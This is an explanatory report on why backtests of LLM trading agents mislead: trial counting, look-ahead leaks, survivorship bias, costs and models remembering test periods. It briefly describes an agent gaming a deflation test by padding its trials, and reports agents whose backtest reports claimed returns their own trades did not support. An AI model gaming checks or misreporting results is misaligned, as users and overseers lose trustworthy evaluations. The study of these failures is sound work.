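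In five shorter runs with GPT-4.1, each with 18 recorded trials, the agent always arrived at the same family of strategies, which trade when prices become more volatile. The five winners gained 26% to 33% from 2022 to 2025, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. None passed the deflation test, with values from 0.15 to 0.29. Their later results were about as good as buy-and-hold after adjusting for risk, so failing the test didn't mean that a strategy would lose money. The five results aren't independent, because three of the strategies were nearly identical and all five traded through the same years.

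Gencay also tested a randomly weighted portfolio of 39 exchange-traded funds covering stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies. It gained 23% from 2017 to 2025, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.55. A developer who showed only those nine years could present the result as a successful out-of-sample test. In the same test, a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 249%.

Gencay is the only author of both studies and built the system they test. The evaluation code and search records for the first study are public, but the full system is available only on request. The approved signals used only prices and trading volumes, so the results provide little evidence about agents that can read news or company accounts.

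### What the corrections miss

Both corrections depend on an honest count of the trials. If Gencay's records had listed only 20 trials with the same variance, the expected maximum would have fallen to about 0.91. The deflated Sharpe ratio of GPT-4.1's winner would then have been about 0.96, high enough to pass with the same returns. Hiding failed trials also lowers PBO, because the winner has fewer competitors.

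Adding trials can be just as misleading. Bailey and colleagues warn that including strategies that were bound to fail makes the winner's rank look better. They also say that when each step of a search uses earlier results, the table should contain only the final strategy from each search. Gencay included every recorded candidate, which is the right way to count how many chances an agent had to get lucky, but it may make PBO look too low if many candidates were poor.

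Counting every trial can make the test too strict when the trials are correlated. In the random-price test, 8,800 unrelated rules would have had an expected best ratio of about 1.9. But many of the rules were small variations on each other, and the actual best was 1.27, close to what 100 unrelated rules would produce. In the later study, Gencay estimated that about 100 trials by an agent contained only 6 to 8 independent streams of returns, although a simpler measure gave between 14 and 32. Over five years, the expected best ratio is 0.65 for eight unrelated strategies and 1.13 for 100.

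But similar strategies also have similar Sharpe ratios, which reduces their variance, V, and makes the test easier to pass. If an agent has made 100 trials and adds another 100 whose scores all equal the average, the higher count raises the expected maximum by 9%, but the lower variance cuts it by 29%, so the threshold falls from 1.13 to about 0.87. An agent rewarded for passing the test could lower the threshold this way without finding a better strategy. Gencay proposes setting a minimum for the variance, or never letting the threshold fall during a search.

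PBO also measures the winner's rank, not whether it makes money. In GPT-4.1's main search, PBO was only 1% because the winner stayed near the top of a group that mostly lost money, but the winner's absolute performance still collapsed. Conversely, if all the strategies are equally good, PBO is high because the winner's rank is mostly chance. In the search using exchange-traded funds, PBO was 80% and the agent's winner did go on to lose 21%. Together, these two searches give little reason to trust PBO as a forecast of profits.

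Neither correction can detect a backtest that used future information or charged too little for trading.

### Backtests compared with later results

The best-known comparison of backtests with later performance uses data from Quantopian, a former online platform where users wrote and backtested trading strategies. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 of these strategies, each with at least six months of results after it was developed. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

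That relationship is weak partly because six months of later results are too noisy to measure a Sharpe ratio well. But Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests a user had run, the further later performance fell short of the backtest. Overfitting would produce that pattern, but noise in the later results alone wouldn't.

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research system in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed software decides whether they pass. The software rejects near-duplicates before testing them and records every attempt. It divides the data into a period for discovering rules, a period for checking them and a final holdout that it can open only once.

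In its thirteenth run on Nasdaq-100 options, the model proposed a rule for selling protection against a fall in the index on Mondays and Tuesdays. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 in the first period and 3.34 in the second. In the holdout, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.26 and its average profit per trade dropped by about 90%. The rule passed eight of the nine holdout checks and still made a small profit, but Zhang rejected it because it lost money in one half of the holdout period.

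The holdout covered only six months and 72 trades, so its Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. Luck could explain part of both the earlier success and the fall. The second period also lasted about six months and had only 43 trades, so 3.34 is much less impressive than it looks.

The same uncertainty affects Gencay's later study, which ran 53 searches. In 16 of them, the agent had no deflation test to pass and reported a strategy every time. In the other 37, the agent had to beat an expected maximum that the system updated as the number of trials grew, and only one search produced an approved strategy. That strategy later had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. No strategy from any search later had a ratio significantly above zero. But on US stocks the final test again lasted only four years, which is too short to confirm a moderate edge.

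A holdout also works only as long as the developer doesn't use it to choose a strategy. Bailey and colleagues add that experienced researchers already know roughly how markets behaved in the holdout years and may unintentionally build that knowledge into a strategy.

### Hypotheses registered in advance

Suppose two developers report the same strategy, with the same Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over the same five years. One wrote down the rule before looking at the data and tested nothing else. The other tried 100 unrelated strategies and reported the best one. The first developer's deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.996, because the expected maximum Sharpe ratio for a single worthless strategy is zero. The second developer's is only 0.56.

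Identical returns are weaker evidence from the second developer, who had 100 chances to find a lucky result and would have reported whichever strategy did best. The first developer would have had to report this strategy even if it had failed. At the 0.95 cutoff, a single registered strategy needs a ratio of about 0.74 over five years, compared with 1.87 for the best of 100.

Registration makes a good result more convincing but doesn't improve the strategy being tested. Gencay tested one registered trading signal on the 39 exchange-traded funds, and its Sharpe ratio fell from 0.34 in the first period to −0.15 in the second. In another test, Gencay's own trading system gained 34% on gold from 2007 to 2016, then lost 13% from 2017 to 2025 while gold itself gained 257%.

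Gencay counted the gold system as a single trial. That is fair if nobody tuned it on the earlier gold prices, but any other versions tried during development would also count. The same caution applies to ideas from published research. Harvey and Liu cite a count of at least 316 factors that researchers had already tested to explain stock returns, so a developer who registers one of the successful factors is using the result of other people's search. Selection can also happen after registration. If 100 developers each register one worthless strategy and only the most successful one publishes, readers again see the best of 100.

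## Errors in the simulated market: timing, stock lists and costs

Corrections for luck and for the number of trials assume that a backtest's returns are accurate. But those returns come from a simulated market, which can misrepresent what was known on a given date, which stocks could be traded, or what it cost to trade them. Many of these errors are forms of look-ahead, in which a test uses information that did not exist at the moment of the simulated decision.

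### News before its publication

The US stock market closes at 16:00 New York time, and many companies publish their results after that. Suppose a stock closes at $100.00 and the company reports unexpectedly high profits at 16:05. The stock opens the next morning at $104.00 and closes at $104.20.

News archives and price tables both carry dates, so developers naturally join them by date, but this can let a backtest trade on news before it is published. For example, a headline published at 16:05 is matched with that day's 16:00 close. The backtest buys at that close, five minutes before the headline appears, and makes 4.2% by the next day's close. Someone who read the headline that evening and bought at the next open would have made 0.2% by the same close, before costs.

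Wang measured this error on 2026 data using a simple trading rule without an LLM. The rule was to buy a stock for one day after a headline about an earnings beat or a raised outlook, and to sell it short after one about an earnings miss or a lowered outlook.

| Average profit per trade | Joined by date, traded from close to close | Replayed by publication time, traded from the next open |
|---|---|---|
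| All trades | +32.0 bp (444 trades) | −6.7 bp (458 trades) |
| After the 178 headlines published after the close | +103.0 bp | −8.3 bp |

The late headlines account for more than all of the profit in the first column. Earnings news is especially prone to this error, because 39% of new earnings headlines came out after the close, compared with 1% of headlines about analysts' ratings. For earnings and company guidance, joining by date gave a higher next-day return in all 12 of Wang's comparisons across the three market periods.

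Giving a trading agent late news distorts its results most when the simulator also fills its orders at a price from before the news. Wang gave two LLM agents the evening's headlines before they decided, but filled their orders at the next morning's open, when the news was already in the price. Over 18 pairs of runs, the extra headlines changed the return by −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −4.4 to +1.9. The agents' worst five-day loss grew by 1.1 points.

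Filling orders at the next open therefore protects against a headline timestamped a few hours too early, but not against one timestamped several days too early. Wang's simulator also treats doubtful timestamps as late. For example, it counts a headline with a date but no time as published at the end of that day.

### Accounts and memories written later

Corrections to company accounts cause a similar problem over longer periods. Suppose a company reports a profit of $1.00 a share in February and corrects it to $0.80 in August. A database that keeps only the latest figure shows $0.80 for February, so an agent in a backtest can sell the shares six months before the correction was published. Point-in-time data avoids this by storing every version of a figure with its publication time.

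Xu and colleagues point out that an LLM agent's memory can also leak future information into a backtest. For example, an agent might lose money on airlines in March and write a note to avoid them when oil prices rise. If the developer restarts the backtest in January without clearing the memory, the agent avoids the March loss. This can happen even if every document the agent retrieves is correctly dated and the note referred only to past events when it was written. A developer who rewrites the prompt after seeing the March loss and then reruns the backtest from January creates the same leak.

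Preventing this requires two timestamps for each note, one for when the agent wrote it and one for when the agent used it. Xu and colleagues checked whether 14 studies fully reported when each kind of input became available and how a signal turned into an order. All 14 did so only in part. For instance, MarketSenseAI, an LLM stock picker, updates its financial data as quarterly reports come out, but its paper doesn't specify when the company descriptions it uses to select similar firms became available. Without such details, readers can't tell whether a leak occurred.

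### Stock lists chosen with hindsight

Survivorship bias occurs when a developer tests a strategy on old prices using today's list of companies, which leaves out those that have since gone bankrupt. Suppose that 95 of 100 companies gain 10% in a year and the other five lose everything. An investor who held all 100 in equal amounts would make 4.5%, but a backtest on the survivors would show a 10% gain, even for an agent that picked among them at random.

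A stock list can contain hindsight even if none of its companies ever came close to failing. The 56 stocks in rta-bench-1 are companies that are large today. Holding them in equal amounts returned 40.1% in 2020, while the S&P 500 fund returned 17.2%. In 2022 the list was 6.2 percentage points ahead of the fund, and in 2026, when it was almost current, it was 0.7 points behind. Hindsight would produce this pattern, since companies are often large today because their shares have done well. However, three periods are too few to establish a trend, and equal weighting could explain part of the gaps.

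The stock list can easily make a trader look skilled. The stocks that Wang's agents bought beat the S&P 500 fund by 1.01% over the next 20 trading days, with a t-statistic of 2.8, but the stocks they sold also beat it, by 0.94%. The purchases alone would therefore suggest that the agents had earned a gain that came mostly from the list. Wang also compared each trade with random stocks from the same list, which removes the list's effect from the result.

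Developers can also introduce hindsight through a rule that seems to be about data quality. FinCon, a trading system in which several LLM agents work together, drew its portfolios from stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have applied that rule on the first day of the test, because it depends on articles published later. Companies tend to attract coverage when something dramatic happens, whether a boom or a collapse, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious. Xu and colleagues note that its effect on FinCon's returns is unknown.

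They found a related problem in CryptoTrade, an LLM agent that trades cryptocurrencies. Its paper justifies the choice of prominent coins with market values from June 2024, but the main tests took place in 2023. The developers may have chosen those coins earlier for other reasons, but the paper gives no date for the choice, so readers cannot tell whether it was made with hindsight.

The remedy is to reconstruct the list of stocks an investor could have chosen from on each date, and to include what happened to those that later left the market. Xu and colleagues assessed the stock lists of 14 studies, and none did this. The reconstruction also has to start from a complete list. Gencay's system reselected its tradeable stocks over time by their past trading volume, but it started from an incomplete list. A fixed list is acceptable if the developer chose it before the test period and claims nothing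 about other stocks.

Gencay cites a re-evaluation of published LLM strategies over two decades and more than 100 stocks, in which their reported advantages shrank substantially. Because the re-evaluation changed both the period and the stock list, it can't show how much of the original advantage came from the choice of stocks.

### What it costs to trade

A broker may charge a commission, and a buyer also pays slightly more than a seller receives at the same moment. If buyers pay $50.01 and sellers get $49.99, this spread costs each side about 2 bp relative to the middle price. Large orders cost more because they use up the best offers and push the price away. Wang's simulator estimates this market impact as:

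impact = daily volatility × √(order size / average daily trading volume)

For a stock with a daily volatility of 2% and $1 billion in daily trading, a $10,000 order moves the price by about 0.6 basis points, while a $10 million order moves it by 20. A backtest with a small account is therefore weak evidence of whether a large fund could use the same strategy.

Costs matter most to strategies that trade often. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna score the tone of each day's headlines, and the scores had a small but statistically significant correlation with the next day's returns (t = 2.5), even with correct publication times. But 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed every day. A cost of 2.7 bp per trade would have eliminated the difference in return between the top and bottom groups, and Wang's simulator charges at least 5 bp, so nobody could have profited from the correlation at those costs.

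Yao and Zheng (2026) illustrate the effect on a whole account in *Beyond Agent Architecture*. They tested a fixed scoring rule, which stands in for an LLM agent, on ten large US stocks from January 2023 to June 2024. The table compares the total returns from this rule, a moving-average rule and holding the stocks.

| Cost of each trade | 0 bp | 10 bp | 25 bp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | +147.1% | +130.7% | +108.1% |
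| Moving-average rule | +124.2% | +109.8% | +89.9% |
| Buy-and-hold | +120.0% | +120.0% | +120.0% |

Both active rules beat buy-and-hold when trading is free, but both trail it when trading costs 25 basis points. The scoring rule loses its lead at about 17 basis points. Yao and Zheng present this comparison only as an illustration. The ten companies include Nvidia and Meta, so they may have been chosen with hindsight. If the paper's notation has its usual meaning, Yao and Zheng also measure each return from the closing price that produced the signal, although they say they avoided this.

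A reproduction of TradingAgents shows a similar loss for a real LLM system. According to Xu and colleagues, it covered five stocks over one year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. Both are far below the system's original ratios, though the periods and stocks differ. One year of data is too little to distinguish either ratio from zero. The halving is more informative, because the same market luck affects both figures if they come from the same trades. However, Xu and colleagues could not reconstruct the portfolio's ratio or account for all the costs from the published results.

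Missing costs are common in published work. Yao and Zheng audited 30 studies of LLM trading and related systems and recorded what a reader could recover from the public material:

| Information about the test | Studies that gave at least part of it |
|---|---|
| When orders were executed | 26 of 30 |
| How the data were divided by date | 25 of 30 |
| A clearly separate test period | 21 of 30 |
| Code, prompts, data or similar material | 18 of 30 |
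| Trading costs or turnover | 14 of 30 |

Yao and Zheng rated the information on costs or turnover as only partial in all 14 studies that covered either. Their ratings concern reporting, so some of the other 16 studies may have charged costs without describing them. The ratings also don't show how many of the 30 results would hold under realistic costs.

The loss from delay is harder to estimate than a commission. An agent needs time to read the news and reason about it, and the price may move before its order arrives. Wang followed ten heavily covered stocks in 2026 and found that, in the first hour after earnings or guidance news, they moved 0.40% in the direction of the news relative to the S&P 500 fund. A trade placed at the end of that hour and held until the next day's close earned another 0.41% after costs, but with a t-statistic of only 1.1. Wang concludes that nothing measurable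 was left after an hour. But the estimate is equally compatible with a useful profit, so it doesn't show how much a slow agent loses.

The agent's own running cost is usually missing as well. *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's reasoning, tool use and continual decisions all cost money. The effect on the return depends on the size of the account. An agent that spends $2 on model calls each trading day costs about $500 a year. That is 5% of a $10,000 account, the size used in Alpha Arena, but 0.05% of a $1 million account.

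### Replaying a run with a random future

Developers can test for look-ahead by changing the future and seeing whether the past changes with it. Wang's version works in four steps:

1. Choose a cut day within the test period.
2. Make three copies of the market in which random values replace every price and headline after that day.
3. Replay the model's recorded replies on each copy, which avoids the cost of calling the model again.
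4. Compare everything the agent would have seen up to the cut day with the original. If a single character differs, information from after the cut has reached the agent.

To test how well this works, Wang planted each of four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs, for a total of 48 leaks. The first joined headlines by calendar date, and the second added the next day's return to the prompt. The third used a time-zone error to make headlines appear four hours early. The fourth dated 5% of headlines three days before they were published.

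The software originally placed its cuts at 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period. With those cuts, the check detected every leak in the 2020 and 2022 runs. In 2026 it detected only the headlines that were three days early and missed the other three kinds of leak in all four runs. None of the 2026 cuts fell on the agents' weekly decision days. A leak that reaches one day ahead changes what the agent sees on the cut day, so the check can detect it only if the agent makes a decision that day.

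When Wang moved each cut to the nearest decision day, the check caught all 48 leaks. It also raised no false alarms in 24 replays of the unaltered software. This is strong evidence that the check can catch these four kinds of leak, but Wang knew what they were when testing it, and accidental leaks may be harder to catch.

The check would also miss some errors whichever cut day is used. If a database has already replaced February's profit with the corrected figure, that figure is before the cut and stays the same in every copy. The same is true of a stock list chosen with hindsight. The check also can't detect an order filled at an impossible price, because it covers only what the agent sees.

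### Temporal non-interference

The replay is a test of a more general requirement, which researchers call temporal non-interference. It borrows an idea from computer security, where a program is safe if changing a secret input can never change its public output. In a backtest, the future is the secret. For every decision time t and every pair of possible data histories D and D′:

if D and D′ contain the same information up to t, then decision at t with D = decision at t with D′

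An LLM's answers vary from run to run, so the comparison has to hold the randomness fixed. Wang's check uses three altered versions of the future data at a few cutoff days. Temporal non-interference means that the result is the same for every possible future at every decision time, so no number of replays can prove it.

Software can sometimes prove that a backtest never uses data before it was available, by analysing the backtest's code instead of running it. The software labels each input with the time it became available, which is often later than the period it describes. For example, sales figures for March may appear on 15 April. Any calculation takes the latest label among its inputs, so an average of sales from January to March is also labelled 15 April. If a decision on 10 April uses that average, the software rejects the backtest.

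This works for common operations such as joins and moving averages. It cannot be fully automated when the data themselves determine when an item becomes available, because no program can then give the right answer for every backtest.

Xu and colleagues stress that the proof holds only if the labelled availability times are trustworthy and the simulator executes orders faithfully. If someone labels the corrected February profit with the original publication date, the software will fail to detect the leak. The software also can't check what a language model learned in training.

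Another approach is to prevent an agent from requesting future data, which is one reason Gencay limited the agent to approved signals. The agent could not write code, could shift data only backwards in time, and had its positions for each day take effect the following day. Gencay argues that telling a model to avoid look-ahead is a weak safeguard if the software still gives it access to future data. The restriction limits what the agent can discover, and someone still has to check the approved signals.

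### Agents that build their own backtests

Many users will ask a general-purpose agent to find the data and write the backtest, which removes most of these safeguards. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. In each session, an LLM played an investor with a particular strategy and revealed details only when the agent raised them. The agent had to find data on the web, build a backtest that used no information from after a given date, and deliver the results. Programs then checked the data and the timing and recalculated the reported figures from the list of trades.

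The study tested four coding agents and a model without tools on ten tasks, with three sessions per task for each. None of the 150 sessions passed. The table shows how many of the 120 coding-agent sessions met each of four requirements, counting only sessions that had also met the previous ones.

| Requirement | Sessions remaining |
|---|---|
| Delivered the investor's strategy | 25 of 120 |
| Kept the data within the cutoff date | 15 |
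| Ran the backtest without look-ahead | 14 |
| Delivered trades that reproduce the reported returns | 0 |

Only one session dropped out at the look-ahead stage, but look-ahead may have been more common. By then, 105 of the 120 sessions had already dropped out, and the table does not show how many of those also used future information. The last row is more worrying for a user, because even the 14 sessions with the right strategy and sound timing reported returns that their own trades did not support.

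The simulated investor was satisfied in 23% of all sessions, but each of those sessions failed at least one of the programs' checks. A user who judges a backtest by reading the report would probably miss such errors too. The standard was strict, because failing any one of 15 checks failed the session. Human experts attributed about 88% of the failures to the agents, and some of the rest may come from the test itself. An agent with a lasting memory eventually learned all ten tasks from the benchmark's feedback, so the tasks were possible.

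### A perfect score from a leak

To show that statistical corrections miss such errors, Gencay deliberately tested a strategy that used future data. It reached a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and passed the tests based on the deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting.

Both tests worked correctly, because they are designed to detect lucky results and the oracle's profits didn't come from luck. A strategy that uses future information does well in every part of the data, so a separate test period wouldn't help either if it has the same leak.

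A Sharpe ratio of 35 is so high that most developers would look for a mistake. Small leaks are more dangerous because their results are believable. The headline rule's profit of 32 bp per trade looks like a modest edge, but it came entirely from matching the news to the wrong price.

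## Language models that remember the test period

A backtest can leak the future to an LLM agent even if it supplies only correctly dated prices and news, because the model also contains knowledge from its training. Suppose a developer tests a model trained on text up to 2025 on the markets of 2022. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. Much of the text about 2022 was written later and describes how things turned out, so the weights can link a stock and a month to what happened next.

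Xu and colleagues looked for safeguards against this leak in 16 studies of LLM trading. None documented them for every model and test period, and 11 did not mention them.

### What a model can remember

The most literal form of memory is recall of figures. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) describes a study in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for past economic and financial data. The model often reproduced values from before its training cutoff almost exactly. Models may recall dates less precisely. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve study in which LLMs gave roughly correct release dates for economic figures but were sometimes wrong by several days.

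Models also remember events together with their consequences. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its stock rose about 318% the next day. Gao and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the stock had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%. If a backtest uses this model to forecast the stock's move from the loan headline, it may only be testing the model's memory.

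A model can also know in general which companies did well. It can favour Nvidia in a 2015 backtest because later texts describe the company as a great success, even if it remembers no particular day from that year. This knowledge helps in any backtest that includes the stock, and it is hard to distinguish from a reasonable opinion about a good company.

Zhu and colleagues found that when a model could see PetroChina's ticker, it described the stock as a defensive blue-chip and recommended buying more. When they hid the ticker and kept the same numbers, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. The recommendation clearly depended on the name, but the model could have learned PetroChina's reputation from texts written before the test period as well as from later ones.

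### Measuring recall

Wang asked several models how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows, without giving them any market data. The table shows the rank correlation between their guesses and the actual moves, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model and period | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 2022 | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.80 |
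| GPT-5.6 Luna, after its cutoff | 0.25 | −0.05 to 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2022 | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2022 | 0.24 | −0.09 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 2022 | 0.06 | – |

GPT-5.6 Luna also named the right direction for 75% of the 2022 moves, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The intervals around its two correlations overlap slightly, but the correlations are about 2.7 standard errors apart if the estimates are independent, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The later correlation of 0.25 could be due to luck, or to general knowledge of which companies do well, which would remain useful as long as those companies kept doing well.

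Gao and colleagues measured recall for each stock and day by letting the model answer "up", "down" or "unknown":

recall score = probability of "up" + probability of "down"

The score was at least 0.95 for about 23% of stock-days from 2012 to 2023, and close to zero for about 42%. It averaged 0.88 in 2020, a year of heavy news coverage. Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and none of the 7,806 queries for 2024 scored above 0.0001.

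### From recall to trading decisions

A model that remembers an outcome doesn't necessarily use it in a forecast. Gao and colleagues tested this by having the model label news headlines as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for a stock. They then fitted an equation to the next day's returns:

return = a × label + b × recall score + c × (label × recall score) + other terms

If c is positive, the labels predict returns better for the days the model remembers. A label one step better was associated with a return 0.14% higher when the recall score was 0 and 0.30% higher when it was 1 (t = 3.64 for the difference).

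Market volatility, rather than memory, could explain that difference, because recall was highest in 2020, when prices were volatile and the same news could move them further. Gao and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but recall scores barely varied that year, so an effect would have been hard to detect. The model's answers to the date-only question are stronger evidence of memory. Up to 2023, they predicted returns without any headline (t = 3.53), and volatility can't explain how the model would get the direction right without news.

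Wang found that giving GPT-5.6 Luna the real names of the stocks did not improve its 20-day forecasts, even though it remembered many of the 2022 moves. In 43 pairs of trading runs, agents given real names and dates returned 1.3 percentage points more than agents in blind runs. They also had a higher beta in 38 of the pairs, by 0.21 on average, so they mostly just had more exposure to the market.

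A model's memory of the test period can affect its decisions even when it doesn't recall how a particular trade turned out. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models on 258 monthly snapshots of US economic data, each containing only figures published by that month. The models proposed trading ideas and predicted a direction for each. Jia measured how much more often they predicted falls in crisis months, such as those of late 2008, than in calm years.

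Some prompts contained the true date, some had no date, and others had a false date 66 months away. Adding the date significantly widened the gap between crisis and calm months in all six of the newest models. With false dates, the models' pessimism tended to follow the date rather than the data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the same answers by false date than by true date.

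This is strong evidence that a date alone can change a model's forecasts, but only for one kind of economic task. Llama 3.1 70B could recall outcomes up to its stated cutoff, yet the date had no measurable effect on its forecasts. Developers therefore have to test both what a model remembers and whether it uses that knowledge in the task.

### Telling the model to ignore the future

The easiest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt that today is, say, 3 March 2022 and that it must not use later information. This works only if the model can separate what it learned about the period before that date from what it learned about the period after. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 responded that it did not know an outcome and then produced the correct value, so asking a model whether it knows the answer is a poor safeguard.

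Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu also found that such instructions did not prevent recall. Jia cites another study in which models told to ignore later events still performed 52% differently from models that really didn't know about them.

A stricter version checks the model's reasoning. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that flags evidence from after the cutoff date and makes the model write a new forecast without it. A final step uses only the evidence that passed the check. This should catch a model that cites next month's earnings, but it checks only what the model writes down. If the model picks Nvidia because of what happened later, it can still justify the choice with valid evidence from 2015.

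### Hiding names and dates

Hiding names and dates removes the easiest cues, but a model can still identify the period from the numbers. In the 2020 crash, the S&P 500 fund lost a third of its value in 23 trading days. A model could guess from such a fall that the data came from March 2020.

Jia asked models to date economic snapshots that lacked dates and other obvious clues. One model correctly dated 3 of 8 snapshots from months beyond its measured memory, so it must have inferred the dates from the figures or guessed well. For GPT-5.4-mini, 57% of the combined effect of dates and context came from the context, so removing only the dates would probably have left most of the leak in place.

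But hiding names can also remove information that an investor would have had. In 2022, anyone could have known what PetroChina was and how it earned its money. An agent that sees real names may therefore trade differently from the blind version, as the 25 PetroChina cases suggest. This means even a perfectly blind backtest wouldn't fully show how the agent will behave for its users.

### Testing after the cutoff

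A test that begins after a model's training cutoff avoids the problem. *StockBench* (2025) tested 13 models this way, having them trade stocks over several months using daily prices, company fundamentals and news. Their returns ranged from −2.8% to +2.5%, while a passive baseline gained 0.4%. Eight models beat the baseline, and all 13 had a smaller maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) than the baseline's 15.2%.

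*StockBench* greatly reduces the risk that a model remembers the test period, but its best model beat the baseline by only 2.1 percentage points, a gap that luck could easily produce over a few months.

The developer also has to know when the model's knowledge really ends. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) explain in *Large Language Models* that researchers can trust a prediction test only if they have a guarantee about the model's training data. Usually the only guarantee is the vendor's cutoff date, which outsiders can't confirm because they can't inspect the data.

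Jia estimated cutoffs independently by finding the last month for which each model could recall outcomes. Across 12 models, these dates ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. For seven of the models, the vendor had stated a date:

| Difference from the stated date | Models |
|---|---|
| Measured memory ended 3 to 8 months earlier | 5 |
| Same month | 1 |
| Measured memory ended 1 month later | 1 |

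This is fairly reassuring for backtesting, because if a model's memory ends before the stated date, a test that starts after that date is still clean. The one-month overrun is within the method's margin of error. But a model that fails to recall something may still have the knowledge in its weights, and a different question might bring it out. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot publish no cutoff dates, and outside estimates for their models conflict. Some newer models also search the web by default, which gives them access to events after their training cutoff.

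Even if one model's cutoff date is correct, a test period that begins after it may overlap with another model's training data. *StockBench* came out in October 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna has a stated cutoff of February 2026, so Luna's training data may cover every day of that test. Wang's 2026 test period begins in January, and three of the six models have cutoffs in that year. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the latest cutoff, in June, and less than half of the period falls after it.

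Models' memory of the test period makes it hard to measure progress. If a new model beats an older one on the same months, it may be better at trading, or its training data may include more about those months. Rerunning both on a new period removes that advantage, but the old results can then no longer be used in the comparison. Live tests have the same limitation.

### Training a model only on older text

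Researchers can also train a model only on text from before the test period. To backtest a strategy on 2015, they would use a model whose training data ends in 2014, and for 2016 they would switch to one whose data ends in 2015. This method can cover decades of market history, unlike a test restricted to the period after a model's training cutoff.

Gao and colleagues list several such models. One has 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and its developers trained it on 1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) filtered by date. Training separate models for many dates is expensive, and those models are usually much smaller than the ones people want to use for trading. If a small model fails to pick stocks in 2015, a larger one without knowledge of the future might still have succeeded. If the small model succeeds, that is good evidence that it can pick stocks but only indirect evidence that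 a commercial model can.

The method also depends on the text being dated correctly. A web page from 2012 that someone updated in 2018 may still carry its original date, and training on it would expose the model to the later information that the method was meant to exclude.

### Subtracting what the model remembers

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, propose a correction called Fin-CAD, which works while the model writes its answer. Before choosing each word, an LLM gives every possible word a raw score, called a logit. Fin-CAD calculates these scores twice, once with the full financial data and once with a prompt designed to bring out memories of the stock and date. It then combines them:

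corrected score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

In a hypothetical example, the data gives "buy" a score of 2.0 and "hold" 1.5, while memory gives them 3.0 and 1.0. If α is 0.5, the corrected scores are 1.5 for "buy" and 1.75 for "hold". The model's probability of buying falls from 62% to 44%, counting only these two options.

The strength α is set for each stock and date, rising when the model is more confident about the stock than usual and falling to zero otherwise. Li and colleagues use this rule to preserve steady opinions, such as the belief that Nvidia is a strong company, which they regard as legitimate reasoning. But in a backtest that starts in 2010, steady confidence in Nvidia may come from hindsight. Fin-CAD therefore targets memories of particular dates but largely preserves the model's general sense of which companies succeeded.

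Li and colleagues tested Fin-CAD on five large US stocks from 2010 to 2020. The final value of accounts run by Qwen2.5-14B was on average 45% lower with Fin-CAD than without it. Its Nvidia account grew from $100,000 to $237,000 instead of $1.09 million. Even without the correction, when the model could still use its memory of the period, it made less than someone who held each stock.

A correction that damaged the model's reasoning could also lower its return, so a lower return doesn't prove that Fin-CAD removed only memory. The results for 2025 were nearly unchanged, but α was zero on most of those days, so they are weak evidence about whether the correction damages reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, a fixed correction cut the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek-7B, by 21 percentage points. Most of the other changes in general tests were much smaller.

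Li and colleagues also had 11 models trade an S&P 500 fund. They compared the models' ranking by Sharpe ratio in 2010–2020 with their ranking in 2025, after every model's stated cutoff.

| Treatment of the 2010–2020 test | Average rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Fin-CAD | 0.85 |
| Hidden names | 0.55 |
| Instructions to ignore the future | 0.48 |

Fin-CAD was the only remedy that improved the match, but the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues ran each model once, the later period was a single year, and the improvement disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is excluded. They tested the method only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It also needs the model's raw scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

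### Lower returns after the cutoff

Jia cites *Profit Mirage* (2025), which examined five LLM trading systems and found that their Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff. Memory of the test period would produce such a fall, but so could a change in the market. If an annualized Sharpe ratio drops from 1.5 to 0.7 between two one-year periods, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4, so luck alone could easily explain it.

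Strategies that can't remember the test period also have good and bad years. Wang's trend-following rule, for example, made a large profit in 2020 and a loss in 2022. Performance can also rise after the cutoff. In Li and colleagues' uncorrected tests, eight of the 11 models had a higher Sharpe ratio in 2025 than in 2010–2020. In Gao and colleagues' study, a one-step improvement in the model's headline label was associated with a 0.21% higher next-day return before the cutoff and a 0.44% higher one after it. The model's labels therefore had some predictive value that didn't come from memory, at least before trading costs. But a rise doesn't rule out memory in the earlier period, because an easier market after the cutoff could hide the loss of that advantage.

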